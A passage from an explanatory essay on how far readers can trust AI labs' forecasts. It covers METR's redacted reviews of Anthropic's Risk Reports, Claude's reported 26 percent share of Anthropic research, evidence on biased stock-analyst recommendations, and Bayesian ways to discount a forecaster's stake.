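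METR wrote that readers now have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". The loss is greatest on forecasters' main question, whether progress will keep accelerating. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding, so skeptics who expect a shortage of computing power or good research ideas to slow the labs down can't examine it.

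Anthropic also showed METR its forecasts of how a future model would score. These would be the fairest test of the company's foresight, because staff made them for internal use and they predict results that will soon be measured. Anthropic could publish them after the model's release, when they would be much less useful to rivals. Readers could then compare them with the model's scores and with what executives were saying at the time.

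Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that the real case for acceleration is stronger than the published one, and he supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the full evidence. METR relied on more than the benchmark index, but it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the argument.

### How independent is METR?

METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also admitted that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions. It can't do this kind of assessment unless a lab gives it access, so Anthropic can influence METR without paying it, whereas the telephone companies that sponsored TFI's forecasts could influence TFI through money.

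Anthropic had used that control during the project. Partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about this.

METR's terms with Anthropic have improved, however. For its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their whole review, though it removed nothing. By November, METR had sole control of its conclusions, and Anthropic could remove only non-public information.

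METR's criticism of an earlier Risk Report, from February 2026, is the best evidence that it will disagree with Anthropic in public. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of employees who used its models, that there was very little risk of the models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the survey was too small, that its questions and answer options were too crude, and that people are bad at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests, and judged that the report did not support that conclusion.

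In May, METR (2026) published two versions of this review, one of the report as it had received it and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. METR told readers to prefer the first. This was sensible, because a reader who saw only the corrected report and a milder review would not have learned about the mistakes.

METR had also complained that Anthropic overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could fully automate the work. The contents page of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research and changes to the redaction rules and the review process for the reports. METR's criticism may have prompted some of these changes, but Anthropic could have made them for other reasons.

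Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not.

### Did Claude lead 26 percent of the research?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic assessed its own work, as OpenAI did with its research intern, and used its own models, the system being assessed, to do the rating.

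A modest error rate could change the result a lot. Suppose Claude led 15 percent of the work. If the rater missed a tenth of that and wrongly credited Claude with 15 percent of the rest, the reported share would be 26 percent.

But the February figure is evidence against an error that large. A rater that wrongly credited Claude with 15 percent of people's work would have reported about 15 percent in February too. So the rise is more believable than the exact level, if Anthropic rated both months the same way. Even then, the rater may have made more mistakes in August, because it is harder to tell who led a project when a person and an AI have passed it back and forth for days.

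Human judges could check this with fairly little effort by rating a random sample of 400 pieces of work without seeing the AI's verdicts. Their estimate would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. They would also need a published definition of "led", because an engineer who picks the question and lets Claude design and run the experiments might reasonably say that either of them led.

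Forecasters are already using these data. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated them and found that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The projected date depends greatly on the curve used. A straight line through 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August reaches 50 percent in February 2027, while the S-shaped curve that TFI used for telephone equipment reaches it around October 2026. Lawton's warning to telephone regulators about projecting from the first few percent also applies here.

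Outsiders could infer little about the speed of progress from even a correct figure. Claude might lead a quarter of the work because it does that work much faster than people could, or because people have given it the routine projects and kept the ones that determine how good the next model will be.

### Will the new auditors look at forecasts?

On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies will also set up internal safety teams. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so some auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

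The announced commitments cover safety and internal controls but not forecasts. An auditor of controls would normally check whether a company follows its own procedures. That could include checking a claim about the present, such as whether Anthropic's 26 percent matches its records, but would not usually include judging whether an executive is right about 2028, just as a financial auditor does not sign off on next year's revenue.

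At Anthropic, claims about progress are hard to separate from forecasts. According to Cotra, the company's threshold for accelerated research applies if it observes a doubled pace or expects one. An auditor checking whether Anthropic was following its policy would therefore have to ask what its staff expected and when they began to expect it. The auditor could then compare those internal forecasts with those in the public Risk Report. Amodei's essays would probably fall outside even this audit, because they appear on a personal website and not in a company report.

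## How much should a stake in the outcome lower a reader's trust?

Auditors are unlikely to judge AI labs' forecasts, so readers have to decide for themselves how much to discount a forecast because of the lab's stake in the outcome. Economists have measured the effect of a stake among stock analysts. Analysts publish their opinions of companies with dates attached, and some of those companies pay the analysts' employers.

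### Banks and the shares they sold

When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank called the underwriter sets the price and finds buyers. The bank's analysts then advise investors on whether to buy the same shares. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, followed 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. They found that in the companies' first year on the market, the underwriters' analysts made 112 "buy" recommendations and analysts at other banks made 102.

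The table gives the average return on the recommended shares, minus the return on companies of similar size.

| Period | Underwriter's analysts | Other banks' analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| 12 months after it | −5.3% | +13.1% |

After a year the gap was 18.4 percentage points, or 15.5 once Michaely and Womack allowed for company size, industry and timing. They found no support for the idea that underwriters' analysts make better recommendations because underwriters examine a company closely before selling its shares. Worse analysts alone don't explain the gap either, because at 12 of the 14 largest banks, the analysts' picks did better among companies that other banks had brought to market than among their own bank's clients. If each bank had an even chance of doing better on either group, 12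 or more would do better on other banks' clients less than 1 percent of the time.

Investors did discount the underwriters' advice. Prices rose about 40% less on an underwriter's recommendation than on another bank's, though that difference could be due to chance. The later returns suggest that the discount was too small. If investors had allowed fully for the bias, returns would have been ordinary even after a very biased recommendation, so the study measures only the part of the bias that investors missed. The other banks weren't entirely disinterested either, because a bank may hope to win business from a company it doesn't yet serve (Agrawal and Chen, 2008, *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*).

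The underwriters' analysts may have been sincere. Companies tend to choose a bank that thinks highly of them, and analysts who have worked on a sale may become attached to the company. But some of the pressure was explicit. Michaely and Womack quote a Morgan Stanley memo setting out the policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients". They also described their results to 26 finance professionals, and 23 thought deliberate bias was a better explanation than honest enthusiasm, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers, although the answer reflected badly on their own business. But these were opinions, and the bankers could not know what other analysts had believed.

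### Optimism and promotion

Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, studied analysts' careers using earnings forecasts made between 1983 and 2000 by 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage houses, the firms that trade shares for investors. They counted a move to one of the ten most prestigious houses as a promotion and a move away from one as a demotion. Among analysts with enough experience to have a record, about 2.7 percent of those outside the top ten houses moved up in a given year, and about 7.8 percent of those at top-ten houses moved down.

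Accuracy helped analysts. The least accurate tenth were 62 percent more likely than others to move down and 52 percent less likely to move up. But among equally accurate analysts, the most optimistic tenth were 38 percent less likely to move down and 90 percent more likely to move up, which would raise the yearly chance of moving up from 2.7 to about 5.2 percent. When analysts covered companies that their own house had underwritten, accuracy seemed to protect them less and optimism more. Accuracy also mattered less during the technology share boom of the late 1990s.

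Optimistic analysts may have had something else that employers wanted, such as a talent for selling, so the study doesn't prove that employers rewarded optimism itself. But optimism was associated with promotion even in a job where the company's results expose a bad forecast within a year. Someone at an AI lab who makes a forecast for 2030 will come up for promotion several times before anyone can check it, so accuracy probably has less influence on those promotions.

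### Did anyone test this on technology forecasts?

The closest equivalent for technology is *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which compared old forecasts with events to test which of nine attributes predicted accuracy. Only the type of method and the time range had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts based on quantitative methods were more accurate than those based on qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

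The BryceTech retrospective analysis recorded nine attributes of forecasts, but the forecaster's stake was not one of them. The closest attribute listed in New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) is the type of publication. A larger study by the same research group, which verified 1,055 forecasts, did not fill this gap. Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), a follow-up that analyzed 423 predictions, did not fill it either. It put a RAND study and *The Limits to Growth* in the same category, "industry organizations, associations, & societies", although neither came from a company with a product to sell. We can't learn how a commercial interest affects a forecast by comparing such categories.

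Fye and colleagues also found that forecast events were as likely to happen later than predicted as earlier. This is weak evidence that stakes don't matter, because errors from opposite stakes could cancel out. If 50 forecasters selling a new technology were each two years too early, and 50 defending an old one were each two years too late, the average error would be zero.

Even the findings about method and time horizon are uncertain. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) was not convinced by the random guesses that both research teams used as a baseline. He also found that very few studies were designed to show what made forecasters accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent long-range forecasting studies had gone back to score the forecasts.

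### Putting a number on distrust

A reader can still reason about a lab's stake by asking two questions. How likely would the lab be to predict this event if it were going to happen? And how likely would it be to predict it if it were not? Bayes' theorem combines the answers with what the reader believed beforehand:

new belief = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the probability the reader gave the event before seeing the forecast, t is the chance that the lab predicts the event if it will happen, and f is the chance that the lab predicts it if it won't.

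Suppose a reader gives an event a 30 percent chance of happening within two years, and then a lab predicts it. The reader thinks the lab would predict it 90 percent of the time if it were going to happen and 60 percent of the time if it weren't. Out of 1,000 such events, 300 would happen, and the lab would have predicted 270 of them. The other 700 would not happen, and the lab would have predicted 420 of them. Of the 690 events the lab predicted, 270 would happen, so the reader's estimate should rise from 30 to 39 percent.

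| Chance that the lab predicts a false event | Belief after it makes the prediction | Belief if it makes no prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 66 percent | 5 percent |
| 60 percent | 39 percent | 10 percent |
| 90 percent | 30 percent | 30 percent |

In the last row, the lab is equally likely to predict the event whether or not it is coming, so the forecast carries no information and the reader's estimate should stay at 30 percent. This is true whether the staff predict every breakthrough because they sincerely expect it or because they are paid to.

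A prediction from a lab with a stake in the outcome can still be useful evidence. In the middle row, it raises a reader's belief by 9 points. If the lab had a good opportunity to make the same convenient prediction and didn't, the reader's belief should fall by 20 points, from 30 to 10 percent.

People sometimes treat a company's self-serving forecast as evidence that the opposite is true, which makes sense only if the company is more likely to make the forecast when it is false. For example, the shares that underwriters recommended had usually been falling, and Michaely and Womack suspected that the banks were trying to prop up the price. A lab in financial trouble might likewise promise a breakthrough because it had no good results to report. If a company is equally likely to make the forecast whether or not it is true, the forecast should not change what readers believe.

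A biased forecast can also be very informative if the bias is steady. If a lab's dates were always exactly a year too early, readers who had learned this could add a year and get the right date. *Analyst Forecast Consistency* reports that analysts with consistent errors are less likely to be demoted, and that some deliberately forecast too low to make their errors more consistent, even though this makes them look less accurate. Todd's rule that a leader's "six months" means six to 18 months is a similar correction, but the wide range shows that the leaders' errors have not been very steady.

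### Three attitudes to a lab's forecast

The case for discounting labs' forecasts heavily is that knowing more did not make the underwriters' advice better. Labs also know more than outsiders, and they have far more money at stake than a bank has in one share sale. A reader who discounts their forecasts heavily may lose little, since benchmark results and outside forecasts are available for many of the same questions. Heavy discounting would look justified if someone scored a complete list of a lab's forecasts and found that they did no better than extending past trends. So far, the evidence on short-range forecasts of what AI can do weighs against it, because most outsiders have predicted progress that was too slow, while lab leaders have predicted progress that was only a little too fast.

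Others treat labs as the best-informed forecasters available. Labs see the scores of their unreleased models and know how much computing power they have ordered. Exxon's scientists show that people inside a company with a large stake can forecast as well as academics. *Conflict or Credibility* contends that stock analysts' conflicts of interest helped the capital markets. A company could be sued if good news in its prospectus proved wrong, so its underwriter's favorable research could credibly pass on inside information that the company could not safely publish. Dario Amodei's essays might do the same for Anthropic, since they are more specific than its prospectus. But if underwriters' research usually worked this way, their recommendations should have predicted which newly public companies would do well, and in Michaely and Womack's sample they didn't.

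The best evidence for trusting labs would be a record of accurate forecasts on questions that others chose, both when progress slowed and when it sped up. A lab would deserve particular credit for publicly forecasting a slowdown before outsiders noticed it, because the forecast could drive away investors.

Readers can also treat a forecast as an attempt to influence its audience, and ask what the lab wants that audience to do. This explains cases that are puzzling if forecasts only report beliefs, such as OpenAI's modest and bold forecasts about scientific discovery, which came six weeks apart. On this view, AT&T's forecast of a million Picturephones was meant to give customers a reason to rent one, and Shell's warning to British ministers was a way to get milder rules. Such a forecast can still be accurate. The chip industry's roadmap was meant to make suppliers invest, and its dates turned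 out to be too cautious.

If a lab changed its published dates before a share sale or a vote in Congress while its internal forecasts stayed the same, that would be evidence that its interests shape the forecasts it publishes. Published dates that held steady after the lab's interests changed would be evidence against this. But knowing a lab's interests doesn't tell a reader how likely the predicted event is, because a lab that benefits from a forecast may also have good evidence for it.

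Internal forecasts like those Anthropic showed METR would do most to settle the disagreement, because they could reveal both what a lab knows and whether it tells the public.

### Are AI labs like telephone and oil companies?

AI labs share with the older companies three conditions that make a biased forecast easy to publish. They hold data that outsiders can't see, as AT&T did when it tested the Picturephone on its own staff. They also gain or lose a great deal of money depending on what people believe, and they score their own forecasts, as BT did.

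But labs often forecast over much shorter periods. BT's futurologists wrote about 2020 in 1995, and TFI made forecasts in 1997 about copper cable in 2015, while lab leaders often talk about the next six to 24 months. Shorter forecasts tend to be more accurate, and people still remember them when they fall due. Labs lose this advantage when they forecast the effect of AI on jobs over a decade.

Public benchmarks also give outsiders a check that Picturephone customers never had, because anyone can compare a forecast of a FrontierMath score with the result. But benchmarks cover tasks that someone can grade, and a lab's most important forecasts, such as when AI will run the lab's research, are about work that is much harder to grade.

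Competition between labs is a weaker safeguard against exaggerated forecasts about AI in general than against false claims about one company's model. AT&T and MCI WorldCom challenged TFI's forecasts because they stood to lose money if regulators believed them. A rival lab has the same incentive to expose a false claim about a competitor's new model. It has much less reason to challenge the belief that AI in general will soon be very powerful, because its own investors are putting money behind that belief too. The banks in Michaely and Womack's sample gave better advice about one another's clients because they had less to gain from those companies' success, but every leading lab stands to gain if people expect rapid AI progress.

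Labs have interests on both sides, as oil companies did. Opposing interests make the direction of bias harder to guess, but the biases may not cancel, because a company can give each audience a different message.

The comparison therefore works best for forecasts about society many years ahead, where labs have little special knowledge and nobody can check the predictions soon. It works least well for a lab's forecast of how its next model will do on a public test.

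### What readers can check

A reader can use a few checks to judge how readily a lab would have made the same forecast if it were false. The easiest to start with is whether the forecast helps the lab with the audience it is addressing. If it does, it deserves less weight, because the lab might have made it anyway. A forecast that is inconvenient for the lab deserves more weight, unless it helps the lab with another audience the reader has overlooked.

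The forecast should also describe an event that someone could score. Muehlhauser contrasts a 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 with a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. The first can be wrong, but the second depends on what "reliable" means, so its author risked very little. A probability also helps, because without one a reader can't tell whether a forecaster who was right half the time was overconfident or had only claimed even odds.

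A complete past record gives a direct estimate of how often a lab's forecasts come true. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the industry, publishes such a record for its own predictions. It counts 33 of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a success rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent if partial successes count as half. The report grades itself, but readers can see every prediction and the reason for each verdict. Even with 69 forecasts, the margin of error on the 48 percent is about 12 percentage points either way.

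A lab that has committed money it would lose if its forecast failed is more likely to believe the forecast. In the example above, a commitment might cut the chance of the lab making the forecast if it were false from 60 to 20 percent. A reader could then put the forecast's probability at 66 percent instead of 39. But the commitment is evidence only that the lab believes the forecast, and the lab may be wrong, as AT&T was about the Picturephone.

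Finally, a reader can look for agreement from people who don't share the lab's stake. In Michaely and Womack's sample, companies that only their underwriter recommended returned 18 percentage points less than similar companies over two years, on average. Companies that only other banks recommended returned 45 points more, and those that both recommended returned 34 points more. Once another bank had recommended a company, the researchers found no sign that the underwriter's support added anything.

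Readers can easily overcount agreement between forecasts. If the reader in the example heard the lab's forecast in an essay, an interview and a podcast, and treated these as three independent predictions, their belief would rise to 59 percent. It should be 39 percent, because the lab has made only one forecast. Forecasts by researchers at different labs aren't fully independent either if the researchers have read the same results.

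People can also depend on a company without being paid by it. Ke and Yu (2006) concluded that analysts biased their earnings forecasts to get better access to companies' managers, and found this pattern whether or not the analyst's employer did investment banking. Outside evaluators of AI labs, such as METR, similarly depend on the labs for access.

Where no independent forecast exists, readers can at least compare the lab's forecast with a simple baseline, such as no change or a continued trend. In the survey that Epoch AI scored, the median forecast for the test of simple computer tasks was about 13 points too low. A forecast of no change would have missed by 48 points, so the respondents clearly had some relevant knowledge.

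Independent forecasts are also getting cheaper. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions. A team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A reader could give such a system the lab's question without mentioning the lab's answer. This works best for plain questions with a date. Many of the labs' forecasts are conditional, for example on whether governments slow AI down, and Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the problems that researchers still need to study.
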